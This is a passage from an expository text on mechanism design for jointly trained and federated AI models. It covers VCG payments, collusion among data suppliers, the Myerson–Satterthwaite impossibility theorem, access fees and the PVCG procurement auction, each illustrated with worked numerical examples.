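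In the notation of the previous section, v_i(k) is the true value of plan k to party i. Let r_i(k) be the value that party i reports, and let k* be the plan that maximises the sum of the reports. The Groves payment to party i is

t_i = (sum of r_j(k*) over every party j except i) + h_i.

The term h_i can be any amount that depends only on the other parties' reports. A negative h_i is a charge.

Party i's utility is its true value plus its payment:

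v_i(k*) + (sum of r_j(k*) over every party j except i) + h_i.

Party i cannot affect h_i, so its report matters only because it helps determine k*. Party i therefore wants the coordinator to choose the plan that maximises its own true value plus everyone else's reported values. The coordinator maximises the same sum, but with party i's reported value in place of its true value. If party i reports honestly, the coordinator chooses the plan party i wants. A false report can at best lead to a plan that is equally good for party i.

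The argument does not depend on the others being honest, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Groves's own result was weaker, since he proved only that honesty is best for each manager when the other managers also behave as the company would want. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits the dominant-strategy version to a 1975 paper by Groves and Martin Loeb, with an earlier proof by Clarke for preferences that a single number can describe.

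Groves and Loeb's setting resembles joint training. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information* describes it as a group of firms that all use an input from a central agency, which knows only the revenue functions the firms report. A jointly trained credit model would be such an input for a group of banks.

### What the suppliers receive

Groves left h_i open. The choice now called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment subtracts the best total the other parties could have reached without party i:

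t_i = (others' reported surplus under k*) − (others' largest reported surplus without party i).

An honest party's utility is then the surplus it adds, which is the largest surplus with it minus the largest surplus without it. A supplier receives its cost plus this added surplus.

If every supplier in the example reports honestly, the coordinator chooses A and B, and the payments are as follows.

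| Supplier | Others' surplus under A and B | Others' best surplus without this supplier | Payment | True cost incurred | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 4 = 12 | 7 (B and C) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 16 − 2 = 14 | 9 (A and C) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 16 − 6 = 10 | 10 (A and B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payment of 5 is also the highest cost that A or B could report and still be chosen. If A reports a cost of r, the plan with A and B has a reported surplus of 12 − r, which is at least the 7 available without A as long as r is no more than 5. If B reports r, the surplus is 14 − r, which must be at least the 9 from A and C, so the limit is again 5. A now receives 5 whether it reports 4.9 or 2, but if it reports 5.5, it loses the sale and the gain of 3 it would have made.

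C could get selected by reporting a cost below 4. If it reported 3.5, the coordinator would use A and C and pay C 4, but C's true cost is 5, so it would lose 1.

C contributes nothing and receives nothing, but its offer of a replacement at 5 lowers the coordinator's total payment from 12 to 10. Without C, the coordinator would have to pay A and B 6 each, because the alternative to using both would be a model trained on only one dataset.

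Of the 10 that the coordinator pays, 6 covers the real costs of electricity, staff time and data cleaning. The other 4 is information rent, which the parties keep because the coordinator does not know their costs. A coordinator who knew the costs could have paid A only 2 and B only 4. The rent moves money from users to suppliers without lowering the surplus.

If the coordinator knows the users' values, it can collect the whole 10 from them. If X pays 6 and Y pays 4, each gains 3. Their gains, plus A's 3 and B's 1, add up to the full surplus of 10. The plan has the largest surplus and the payments balance, so the outcome is fully Pareto efficient. This works because X and Y have no private information here, so charging them gives them no reason to lie. When the users' values are also private, their payments can fall short of what the suppliers are owed.

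Cong and colleagues later used the same payment for suppliers in federated learning, with a limit on how much each could contribute.

### Mergers and side deals

The proof covers one party changing its report on its own, but not parties acting together. Vickrey assumed no collusion in his second-price auction and noticed that sellers in his agency scheme would gain by merging. The same is true in the example. If A and B merged, the alternative to using the merged firm would be C alone, with a surplus of 5. The coordinator would then have to pay the merged firm 16 − 5 = 11, whereas it paid the two firms 10 when they were separate.

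The parties can also gain without merging. If C reports a cost of 6 instead of 5, the payments to A and B rise to 6 each, and C loses nothing because the coordinator wasn't going to use its data. A and B could together pay C 1 in return, leaving all three better off at the users' expense. Vickrey saw that sellers who could predict the market price could do the same. By exaggerating the cost of units they did not expect to sell, they could raise one another's payments without changing who sold what.

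Neither arrangement changes the plan, which remains A and B. Clarke similarly expected that any side deals users made to cut their excess payments would leave the amount of the public good at its optimum, and that in large groups the possible savings would be too small to be worth the trouble. This is less reassuring for joint training, where a project may have only a handful of hospitals or banks that already know each other well.

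Suppliers can also settle on the wrong plan without any agreement. Suppose they know one another's costs, and B reports 100 because it expects C to bid very low. C reports 0. The coordinator then uses A and C and pays C 6, so C gains 1. B can't do better by changing its report, because it would have to report 3 or less to be chosen and would receive only 3. This Nash equilibrium has a surplus of 9 instead of 10, and it is fragile because C would lose 1 if B reported honestly. It is possible even though honest reporting is dominant, since dominance means that an honest report never does worse than a false one, and a false one can sometimes do just as well.

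### Why the payments have to take this form

No rule can avoid the rent of 4 if it must always choose the efficient plan, make honesty a dominant strategy and leave no supplier worse off.

Suppose the coordinator uses some other rule of this kind. B and C report 4 and 5, and A's cost could be any number. The coordinator must choose A when A's cost is below 5 and leave it out when the cost is above 5. Every report that gets A chosen must earn the same payment, p, or A would make the report that pays most. Likewise, A must receive a single amount, q, whenever it is left out.

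If A's cost is 4.99, it must prefer being chosen, so p − 4.99 is at least q. If its cost is 5.01, it must prefer being left out, so q is at least p − 5.01. The same applies however close the cost is to 5, so p − q must be exactly 5. A supplier that might be left out will join only if q is at least 0, so p is at least 5. The same reasoning applies to B, so the least the coordinator can pay A and B together is 10.

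Laffont and Green (1977) proved the general result in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*: the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that always reach the optimum and have dominant strategies. They called these outcomes Pareto optima, but the term can only refer to the decision, not the payments, because Groves payments need not add up to zero.

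Their proof allowed the parties to have any preferences at all. A coordinator usually knows more than that. It might know, for example, that each extra dataset is worth less than the one before. Holmström showed that such knowledge usually doesn't make room for cheaper rules. It doesn't help if any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other without passing through an impossible one, which is always true when the average of any two possible valuations is also possible.

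Holmström's proof supposes that party i's payment is a Groves payment plus an extra term that may depend on its own report. Honest reporting maximises the party's utility without the extra term and, if the rule is truthful, with it too. Both utilities therefore have zero slope at the honest report, so their difference, the extra term, must have zero slope there as well. Because this holds for every valuation along the smooth path, the extra term is constant along the path, and the whole payment is a Groves payment.

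The result fails when there are gaps between a party's possible valuations. If the coordinator knows that A's cost is either 2 or 8, it can pay A 2 for its data. A would accept if its cost were 2 and would not claim a cost of 2 if it were really 8, so the rent of 3 disappears. Holmström gave a subtler exception, in which a party's valuation has a kink exactly at the efficient plan. Because of the kink, the party would lose from even a tiny lie, so it stays honest even if its payment rises slightly with its own report. He thought that, for practical purposes, anyone who wants dominant strategies has to accept the Groves scheme and its faults, above all that the payments need not balance.

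### Why the budget rarely balances

When the coordinator knew X's and Y's values, it could charge them what it owed the suppliers. If every party's information is private, exact balance is generally impossible, and the decision about B's dataset is enough to prove it.

Let X's value x and Y's value y each be anything from 0 to 4. The dataset costs 4, and each user pays 2 towards it if the coordinator buys it. Any further payments between X and Y must add up to zero. By Holmström's theorem, these have to be Groves payments. Each user then receives the other's net value under the chosen plan plus an h that depends only on the other's report, and the two payments add up to

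S(x, y) + h_X(y) + h_Y(x),

where S is the surplus, x + y − 4 if the coordinator buys the dataset and 0 if it does not. For the budget to balance, this must be zero for every x and y. Four cases are enough to show that it can't be:

- x = 4, y = 4: h_X(4) + h_Y(4) = −4
- x = 0, y = 0: h_X(0) + h_Y(0) = 0
- x = 4, y = 0: h_X(0) + h_Y(4) = 0
- x = 0, y = 4: h_X(4) + h_Y(0) = 0

The left sides of the first two equations add up to the same four terms as the left sides of the last two, but the right sides add up to −4 and 0, respectively. In general, some money has to come in from outside or be left over, though there are exceptions, such as certain quadratic preferences.

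Clarke's rule always leaves the difference with the coordinator. In the earlier version of this decision, X paid 2 and Y paid 3 for a dataset that cost 4. The plan is allocatively efficient, but the outcome is Pareto efficient only if the coordinator keeps the remaining 1 and counts as a party. Vickrey explicitly included the seller among the parties whose losses count when he analysed the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone bids. He called the result Pareto-optimal when the bidders' values come from the same distribution.

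Refunding the excess money to X and Y can change what they report if the refund depends on their reports. Clarke suggested paying out the expected excess as a lump sum before anyone reports, which leaves a surplus or deficit whenever the actual excess differs from the forecast.

The excess shrinks relative to the total cost as the number of participants grows. Under some simplifying assumptions, Clarke estimated it as a fraction of that cost at (D²/2)/(n − 1), where n is the number of participants and D is the relative gap between a participant's assigned price and the price that the others' reports imply. With eleven participants and a gap of 10 per cent, the excess is 0.05 per cent of the cost. With five participants and a gap of 50 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. A city funding a public good would lose almost nothing, but a small consortium whose members value the model very differently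 could lose a noticeable amount.

### Balancing the budget with expected externalities

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's "Incentives and Incomplete Information" and Kenneth Arrow's "The Property Rights Doctrine and Demand Revelation under Incomplete Information" presented the same way to balance the budget exactly. The mechanism gives a weaker guarantee of honesty, called Bayesian truthfulness. Honest reporting is best on average if the others are honest, but it may not be best against every possible set of reports.

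A Groves payment gives each party the value that the others actually get from the chosen plan. Arrow and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet replaced this with the value that the others can be expected to get, given the party's own report and the probabilities of everyone else's. This is the party's expected externality, which can be written G_i(r_i). Each party receives its own G_i and pays an equal share of everyone else's:

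t_i = G_i(r_i) − (sum of G_j(r_j) over every party j except i)/(n − 1).

Each G_j appears once in full and again, with the opposite sign, in n − 1 equal shares, so the payments always add up to zero. Party i's report affects only the first term of its payment, since the second depends only on the others' reports. On average, the first term works like the Groves payment, so truthful reporting is still party i's best choice.

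In the decision about B's dataset, suppose it is common knowledge that each user's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, independently of the other's. If the two split the cost equally, a user whose value is above 2 would report 4 to make the purchase as likely as possible, and a user whose value is below 2 would report 0. With true values of 3 and 1.5, the dataset is worth buying, but the reports of 4 and 0 would add up to exactly its cost, so the coordinator couldn't tell whether to buy it.

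If X reports x, the coordinator buys the dataset whenever Y's value is at least 4 − x. Y's gain from the purchase is y − 2, so X's expected externality is

G(x) = ¼ ∫ (y − 2) dy from 4 − x to 4 = ½ − (x − 2)²/8.

This amount is largest when x is 2 and falls to zero at either end. A user who reports an extreme value pushes the decision one way regardless of what the other user wants, and receives less as a result.

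Suppose X's true value is v and it reports x. The chance of a purchase is x/4, so X's average gain is (v − 2)x/4 + ½ − (x − 2)²/8, minus a term X cannot affect. The slope of this gain with respect to x is (v − x)/4, which is zero only when x equals v, so X does best by reporting v.

With the actual values of 4 and 2, G is 0 for X and ½ for Y. X therefore pays Y ½ on top of its share of the cost, so X pays 2.5 in total and Y pays 1.5. These payments exactly cover the cost of 4, and the outcome is Pareto efficient without counting the coordinator.

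But if X knew that Y's value was 2, it would do better to report 2 as well, because the coordinator would still buy the dataset and X would save ½. Honest reporting is best only for a user who is unsure about the other's value, so the mechanism is less robust than a Groves scheme in a small group whose members know each other's values.

It also requires more of the coordinator, who has to know the probabilities to calculate G. There may be no reliable probabilities for a kind of model that no one has bought before. The proof further assumes that what a party believes about the others does not depend on its own value. This is doubtful in joint training, because a hospital that would gain a lot from a diagnostic model has reason to think other hospitals would too. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this independence condition very restrictive. They proved that a weaker condition on beliefs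 is enough when each party has finitely many possible types, but left open whether the weaker condition is necessary.

The mechanism also gives some users a reason not to take part. A user whose value is 0 has a G of 0 and pays the other user's G, which averages 1/3, for a dataset that it has no use for and that the coordinator will almost certainly not buy.

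## Why efficiency, participation and a balanced budget conflict

In the three-supplier example, the coordinator knew what the model was worth to X and Y, so it could bill them for the 10 it owed A and B. If X and Y keep their values private too, the coordinator has to use VCG payments on both sides to get honest reports.

| Party | Others' surplus under A and B | Others' best surplus without this party | Net payment received | Gain |
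|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 − 6 = 1 | 3 (A alone) | −2 | 7 |
| Y | 9 − 6 = 3 | 3 (A alone) | 0 | 7 |
| A | 12 | 7 (B and C) | 5 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 9 (A and C) | 5 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 (A and B) | 0 | 0 |

The coordinator collects 2 and owes 10, so it runs a deficit of 8. The project creates a surplus of only 10, but the parties' gains add up to 18 because the coordinator's deficit funds the other 8.

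Y pays nothing because the model is non-rival, and X would benefit just as much from the plan with A and B if Y did not exist.

The coordinator could try to recover the 8 with joining fees. A fee that doesn't depend on a party's own report leaves its incentive to report honestly unchanged, and X and Y could each afford 4. But the coordinator has to set X's fee without knowing X's value. If X stood to gain only 3, a fee of 4 would drive it away. If X might have no use for the model at all, any fee could drive it away.

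### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no payment rule can avoid this problem, even with one seller and one buyer. In their model, the seller owns a single object. Each party knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range in which every value is possible. The two values are independent, and both parties have quasi-linear utility and care only about their average gain. In joint training, the seller corresponds to the supplier of an essential dataset, and the buyer to the only user of the resulting model.

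They asked for a mechanism that meets four requirements:

- Honest reporting is each party's best choice on average when the other is honest.
- Neither party, knowing its own cost or value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No money comes in from outside.
- The deal goes ahead whenever the user's value exceeds the supplier's cost, and only then.

If the range of possible costs overlaps the range of possible values, no mechanism can combine efficiency, truthful reporting, voluntary participation and a balanced budget. Giving up one makes the other three possible. VCG payments need outside money, the expected-externality mechanism leaves some parties worse off than if they had not taken part, and a fixed price sometimes prevents a worthwhile deal.

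The theorem covers haggling and arbitration as well as formal auctions, because of the revelation principle. Whatever procedure two parties use, a coordinator could instead ask them for their figures, work out what each would have done in that procedure, and impose the same result. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, add that the theorem extends to bargaining over time. If both parties discount the future at the same rate, a delayed deal is equivalent to a smaller chance of an immediate one.

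### A proof from the VCG deficit

Ausubel and colleagues prove the theorem from the deficit that VCG payments create, an approach they take largely from Steven Williams. Suppose the supplier's cost is c and the user's value is v. If v is greater than c, the user pays c and the supplier receives v under VCG. Each gains the whole surplus, v − c, but the deal creates that surplus only once, so the coordinator has to cover the difference. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.8, the user and the supplier each gain 0.5 and the coordinator loses 0.5.

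Every other truthful and efficient mechanism gives the parties the same average gains, apart from a joining fee. Suppose a user's value v rises slightly. If the user kept reporting the old value, its average gain would rise by the increase in v times its chance of getting the model. Honest reporting is already best, so updating the report adds nothing more to first order. The average gain therefore rises with v at a rate equal to the chance of getting the model. Efficiency determines that chance at every v, so it also determines the average gain at every v up to a constant, which acts as the fee. The same argument applies to the supplier.

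Each party's fee can't exceed the average gain of the type that gains least. This is the user with the lowest possible value, L, and the supplier with the highest possible cost, H. L is less than H because the ranges overlap. In total, the coordinator can charge at most the average of L − c plus the average of v − H, with negative differences counted as zero.

This is never enough. Take any deal worth making, so that v is greater than c:

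- If L − c and v − H are both positive, they add up to (v − c) − (H − L), which is less than v − c.
- If only one is positive, it is less than v − c, because v is above L and c is below H (outside cases with zero probability).
- If neither is positive, they contribute nothing towards a deficit of v − c.

If the deal is not worth making, there is no deficit, and both amounts are zero. On average, then, the fees fall short of the deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the shortfall equals

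∫ (chance that the value exceeds t) × (chance that the cost is below t) dt, from L to H.

An outside funder would have to pay at least this much to make efficient trade possible.

### The best rule that pays for itself

Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Efficient trade yields an average surplus of 1/6. A user with value v gets the model with probability v, so its average gain before any fee is v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all users. The supplier's average gain is also 1/6. The two gains total 1/3, twice the surplus. A fee cannot cover the difference, because a user with value 0 and a supplier with cost 1 gain nothing and would not take part if charged. The smallest subsidy is therefore 1/6, equal to the entire average surplus.

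Without a subsidy, the coordinator has to turn down some worthwhile deals. When it lets a user with value v have the model, it also raises the gain of every user with a higher value, because they could pretend to have value v. A fraction 1 − v of possible users have a higher value, so the user's average gain is the average of 1 − v over the deals made. By the same reasoning, the supplier's average gain is the average of c. The deals have to create enough surplus to cover both gains, so the average of v − c must be at least the average of 1 − v + c, which means the gap between value and cost must average at least 1/2 among the deals made.

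If every worthwhile deal goes ahead, the average gap between value and cost is only 1/3, short of the 1/2 needed to balance the budget. Dropping the deals with the smallest gaps raises the average while losing the least surplus. If deals go ahead only when the gap is at least g, the average gap is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. The best self-financing rule therefore requires the value to exceed the cost by at least 1/4. Its average surplus is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum.

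A simple bargaining game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied achieves this. The supplier and the user name prices at the same time, and if the user's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a supplier with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a user with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.2 and a value of 0.8, the supplier asks for about 0.38, the user offers about 0.62, and they trade at 0.5. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the supplier asks for about 0.52 and the user offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

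Myerson and Satterthwaite also analyzed the case where the parties can trade only through a broker who wants to make a profit. A coordinator running a data marketplace could be such a broker. The broker makes the most profit by allowing trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2.

| Rule | Smallest gap at which trade occurs | Average surplus | Share of maximum | Coordinator's average balance |
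|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0 | 1/6 | 100% | −1/6 |
| Best self-financing | 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Best for a broker | 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% | +1/24 |

### Where the theorem does not apply

If both parties know that a deal is worthwhile, a fixed price is enough for efficient trade. For example, if the seller's cost is at most 0.4 and the buyer's value is at least 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5. Both parties could plausibly know this for many datasets, such as records that a hospital has already cleaned for its own use and that would clearly improve a model.

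Gaps within the ranges of possible values can also make full efficiency possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is fully efficient. But if every value in between has even a small probability, no mechanism with voluntary participation and a balanced budget is fully efficient.

The theorem also assumes that the parties' values are independent. When they are correlated, a coordinator can sometimes use one party's report to check another's. Cong and colleagues use this idea to collect the users' full value in federated learning.

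Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption of quasi-linear utility. It shows that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Efficiency here means Pareto efficiency, not the largest money surplus.

### Shared models and large groups

For a shared good that everyone can use, the problem gets worse as more parties join. Lehrer and Neeman explain why in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (2000). People who gain from a project want to understate their gains so that they pay less, and people who lose want to exaggerate their losses. Only the risk that a lie will stop the project restrains them. In a large group, one report hardly affects the decision, so that restraint disappears.

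Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied this problem for a firm that must compensate people for pollution. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, when each person's gain or loss is known only to them and is independent of the others'. They proved, under mild conditions, that the chance of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

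Suppose a group trains a model that no member can be stopped from using. Each member's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and preparing the data costs a known 3/16 per member. The average value is 1/2, so the model is almost always worth training. But for members to report their values truthfully, a member with value v must keep an average of 1 − v whenever the model is trained, which leaves at most 2v − 1 toward the cost. That amount averages zero over all possible members, so if the model is almost always trained, their payments cover almost none of the cost.

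The project can therefore pay for itself only if it is limited to cases where the group values the model unusually highly. The average value across those cases has to be about 0.59. With ten members, the best rule leads to training about 37% of the time. With a hundred, this falls to about 0.15%, because the average of a hundred values is rarely that far from 1/2.

Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields as a real case. Several owners often drill into one reservoir, and they would do better to develop it as a single unit, which is called unitisation. The owners generally agreed that unitisation was efficient, but in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's oil fields and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unitised.

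These results assume that the total cost rises with the size of the group. This fits a federation in which each new member has to prepare its own data, but not a single training run whose cost stays the same however many people use the model. Norman (2004), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, notes that when the cost is fixed, a large group can come close to full efficiency if there is a limit to how much of the good anyone can provide. Each user's charge then shrinks faster, as the group grows, than the chance that the user's report will decide the outcome.

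### Buying data in a large market

In markets for ordinary goods, private information matters less as the market grows. In 1992, Preston McAfee described a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit bids. It is truthful and voluntary, and it never runs a deficit. At worst, it cancels the least valuable of the worthwhile trades and uses the cancelled pair's bids to set the prices for the other trades. Suppose three buyers bid 9, 7 and 5, and three sellers ask for 1, 3 and 4. The auction cancels the trade between the buyer who bid 5 and the seller who asked for 4, charges the other two buyers 5 each and pays the other two sellers 4 each. The surplus is 12 out of a possible 13, and the auctioneer keeps 2 of that.

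Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1994 result by Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams for a market with m buyers and m sellers, in which the price balances reported supply and demand. As m grows, each trader's misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the lost surplus in proportion to 1/m², so ten times as many traders would cut the loss to about a hundredth.

Competition reduces the conflict. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to a rival with a similar cost, and a buyer who bids too little loses the good to another buyer. In data purchases, the relevant competition is among suppliers. In the three-supplier example, C's cost is the most that A and B can each be paid. If it were 4.1 instead of 5, A and B would receive 4.1 each, and their combined information rent would fall from 4 to 2.2. With many suppliers of similar data, the rent would be small.

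The problem is worse if the project needs every supplier's consent, as it may when data have no close substitute, such as a hospital's records of a rare disease. Suppose a model is worth 80 to its users and needs data from a hundred clinics, each with a private cost between 0 and 1. The total cost is about 50, so the project is nearly always worthwhile. But no clinic's report has much effect on whether the project happens, so each asks to be paid as if its cost were close to 1. The coordinator would need almost 100 to pay them, which is more than the model is worth, so the project fails.

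Users don't compete for a non-rival model, so competition doesn't restrain them from misreporting their values. A user who claims a low value loses nothing to a rival, and if it can still use the model, it loses almost nothing.

### Charging for access

The coordinator can restore some of that pressure by shutting out people who don't pay. Norman showed that, in a large group, providing a fixed quantity of an excludable good and charging a fixed fee for access does almost as well as the best mechanism. The coordinator announces a fee, provides the good if the fees people agree to pay would cover the cost, and admits only those who pay. Members have no reason to lie about whether the good is worth the fee to them, no one has to join at a loss, and the coordinator never runs a deficit.

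In the example with a cost of 3/16 per member, a fee of f raises f(1 − f) per member, because a fraction 1 − f of them value the model at more than f. A fee of 1/4 just covers the cost, so in a large group a slightly higher fee would almost certainly fund the model. About a quarter of the members would not get it. They value it at 1/8 on average, and giving them access would cost nothing, so excluding them loses 1/32 of surplus per member. The remaining surplus is 9/32 per member, or 90% of the maximum of 10/32. If a large group could not exclude anyone, it would almost never train the model.

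A fee of 1/2 raises the most money, 1/4 per member. If the cost is between 1/4 and 1/2 per member, the model is worth training but no fee raises enough to pay for it. Norman proved that the chance of provision goes to zero in that case and to one when the best fee raises more than the cost.

A profit-maximising coordinator would charge 1/2, excluding half the members and lowering the surplus to 6/32. If the only decision is whether to train a given model, Norman found that profit-maximising and surplus-maximising providers decide the same way in a large group, so the loss comes entirely from the high fee. If the profit-maximising provider can also choose the model's quality, it generally chooses a lower quality than the self-financing project would.

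Samuelson objected to charging for access to television because letting one more family watch costs nothing. Norman answers that exclusion is worth the surplus it loses only when people can refuse to join and no outside money is available. Otherwise, the coordinator could force everyone to contribute or use outside money, and exclusion would lose surplus for no benefit. Exclusion also has to be practical, which is doubtful for participants in federated learning.

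Fees work less predictably in small groups. In the three-supplier example, the coordinator could offer 4.5 for each of two datasets and charge X and Y 4.5 each. A and B would accept, C would refuse, and the project would reach its full surplus of 10 with a balanced budget. But the coordinator would have to guess the right prices. If the model trained on one, two or three datasets were worth only 3, 4 or 4.5 to Y, using A and B would still be the best plan, with a surplus of 7, but Y would refuse to pay 4.5 and the coordinator would have only half the money it needed.

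Fang and Norman (2008), in *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, found that selling several such goods as a bundle can raise the chance of providing a worthwhile good from zero to one and reduce the number of people shut out. Their model assumes that each person's value for a good is either high or low. A user's total value for many unrelated AI models is easier to predict than its value for any one of them, so a single fee for all of them turns fewer users away.

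### Efficiency among truthful mechanisms

If no mechanism can reach the maximum surplus, comparing mechanisms with that maximum gives little guidance about which to choose. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmström and Myerson, 1983) compares six definitions of efficiency. Three, like the classical definition, ignore whether people have a reason to be honest. The other three compare a truthful rule only with other truthful rules. A truthful rule is "incentive efficient" if no other truthful rule would make someone better off and no one worse off.

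Within each group of three, the definitions differ in when the parties judge the rule:

- Before they learn their own types ("ex ante"), each party considers its average gain over all the types it might have.
- Once each party knows only its own type ("interim"), a change counts as an improvement only if it harms no type of any party.
- After everyone's type is known ("ex post"), a change must harm no party under any combination of types.

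The ex ante test is the hardest to pass. A change that helped some types and harmed others could raise every party's average payoff, so a rule might fail this test and still pass the interim test. The interim test is usually the relevant one in a consortium whose members already know their own costs, because a member with a high cost won't accept a loss on the grounds that it would have gained with a low cost.

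Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which an object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer, each equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Suppose a mediator always recommends worthwhile trades at the price halfway between the two reported values. An honest seller whose value is 0 gets 50 from a buyer with a value of 100 and 10 from one with a value of 20, for an average of 30. If the same seller claims a value of 80, it sells only to a buyer with a value of 100, but at a price of 90, so it averages 45 and does better by lying.

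Myerson's solution changes the prices and sometimes blocks a worthwhile trade. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer 100, they trade at 50. If only one of them reports its eager value, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager party a gain of 20 and the other nothing. A seller with a value of 0 now gains 33.3 on average whether it reports 0 or 80, so it has no reason to lie. Overall, there is a 1/12 chance that a worthwhile trade is blocked.

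Each failure to trade is inefficient in the classical sense, because both parties could gain from trading. The rule that allows these failures is still efficient in Myerson's sense, because the risk of losing the trade gives eager parties a reason to report honestly. A coordinator that turns down a dataset worth slightly more than it costs may therefore be following the best available rule.

Such a rule is hard to stick to. In the bargaining game with costs and values from 0 to 1, Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the offers show a positive gain of less than 1/4 in 7 cases out of 32. Both parties then know that they could profit from a trade, but the rule forbids it. If they expected a second chance, they would bargain differently the first time. Holmström and Myerson found that the parties might unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. They called a rule "durable" if the parties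 would not unanimously reject it, and proved that some rules are both durable and incentive-efficient.

### Second best and who could cover the deficit

For a training project, the "second best" is the rule with the largest average surplus among those that are truthful, voluntary and self-financing. It may leave out a worthwhile dataset or refuse the model to a user who would cost nothing to serve. Finding it requires more information than computing VCG payments, because the coordinator has to know how likely different costs and values are.

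The parties can do better by committing before they learn their own values or costs. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) point out that, in Rob's pollution setting, the parties can reach the full surplus if the person affected learns the harm only after signing the contract. In the example with one supplier and one user, each could agree in advance to pay 1/12 for an efficient VCG mechanism. The two fees cover the average deficit of 1/6, and each party expects to gain 1/12 overall. But a user that later found its value to be below about 0.41 would expect to lose and want to leave, so the contract would have to prevent that. A group of hospitals might be able to commit this way if they signed before any of them had checked its records, but not if some already knew that they had little use for the model.

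Ausubel and colleagues note that a financier who doesn't mind risk can absorb temporary surpluses and deficits, so an investor or bank could smooth out the coordinator's balance from one project to the next. If the coordinator runs a deficit on average, someone still has to fund it. A sponsor that wants the model for its own reasons might do so. In the three-supplier example, a technology company that expected to gain more than 8 from the model's success could pay the whole shortfall and still profit. But the company would then be a user too, so the surplus should include its value.

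Governments can pay for a project through taxes because taxpayers can't opt out. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design gives this as a reason why public goods may need different institutions from private ones. But raising taxes has a cost. For one supplier and one user with costs and values from 0 to 1, a subsidy of 1/6 raises the average surplus from 9/64 to 1/6, a gain of 5/192. The subsidy is only a transfer, but if raising each dollar of tax wastes more than about 16 cents, the waste exceeds the gain and the self-financing rule is better.

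## A procurement auction for federated learning, 2019–2024

Between 2019 and 2024, Mingshu Cong, Xi Weng, Han Yu and several co-authors tried to design a payment rule for federated learning that is efficient, truthful, voluntary and self-financing. They started with a 2019 workshop paper on basic concepts. In July 2020 Cong and colleagues presented Procurement-VCG, or PVCG, an auction in which suppliers bid to contribute data and receive VCG payments from the coordinator. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out combining the four properties in this setting, because PVCG relies on users whose values are correlated.

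The goal was always to maximize social surplus, but the name for it changed. In 2020 the main result appeared under the heading "allocative efficiency". In June 2024 Cong and colleagues published a rewritten account of PVCG, with the same result under the heading "Pareto efficiency".

### Bids, acceptance and payment

In PVCG, each supplier submits a sealed bid that reports its capacity (the most data it can offer) and its cost of providing any given amount. The coordinator then chooses an acceptance ratio for each supplier, the share of the offered data it will take, to maximize the total surplus according to the reports. The suppliers deliver the accepted amounts, and a supplier that falls short pays a heavy penalty. Finally, the coordinator pays each supplier its VCG payment plus an adjustment that depends only on the other parties' reports.

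Suppose a model trained on T units of data is worth 24√T to its users. Supplier D can provide 4 units at a cost of 3 each, and supplier E can provide 10 units at a cost of 4 each. One more unit of data is worth 12/√T, which falls to E's cost of 4 when T is 9. The coordinator therefore takes all 4 of D's units and 5 of E's. The model is worth 72, the data costs 12 from D and 20 from E, and the surplus is 40.

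| Supplier | Offered | Accepted | Cost | VCG payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 20 | 24 | 4 |

Without D, the coordinator would take 9 units from E, for a surplus of 36. With D, the model's value minus E's cost is 52, so D receives 52 − 36 = 16. Without E, the coordinator would have only D's 4 units, again for a surplus of 36, and E receives 60 − 36 = 24.

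### Why suppliers report honestly

VCG payments give suppliers no reason to lie about cost, because the plan that results from an honest report is the one that benefits the supplier most. Preventing lies about capacity takes an extra step, because a supplier can promise data it does not have.

Suppose a supplier lies about its cost, its capacity or both. If the coordinator accepts no more than the supplier's real capacity, the same plan was available under an honest report, so the lie can't increase the supplier's gain. If the coordinator accepts more, the supplier falls short and pays the penalty. An honest supplier never loses, because the coordinator could always have left it out. A penalty that wipes out the gain from the lie is therefore enough to make lying no better than honesty.

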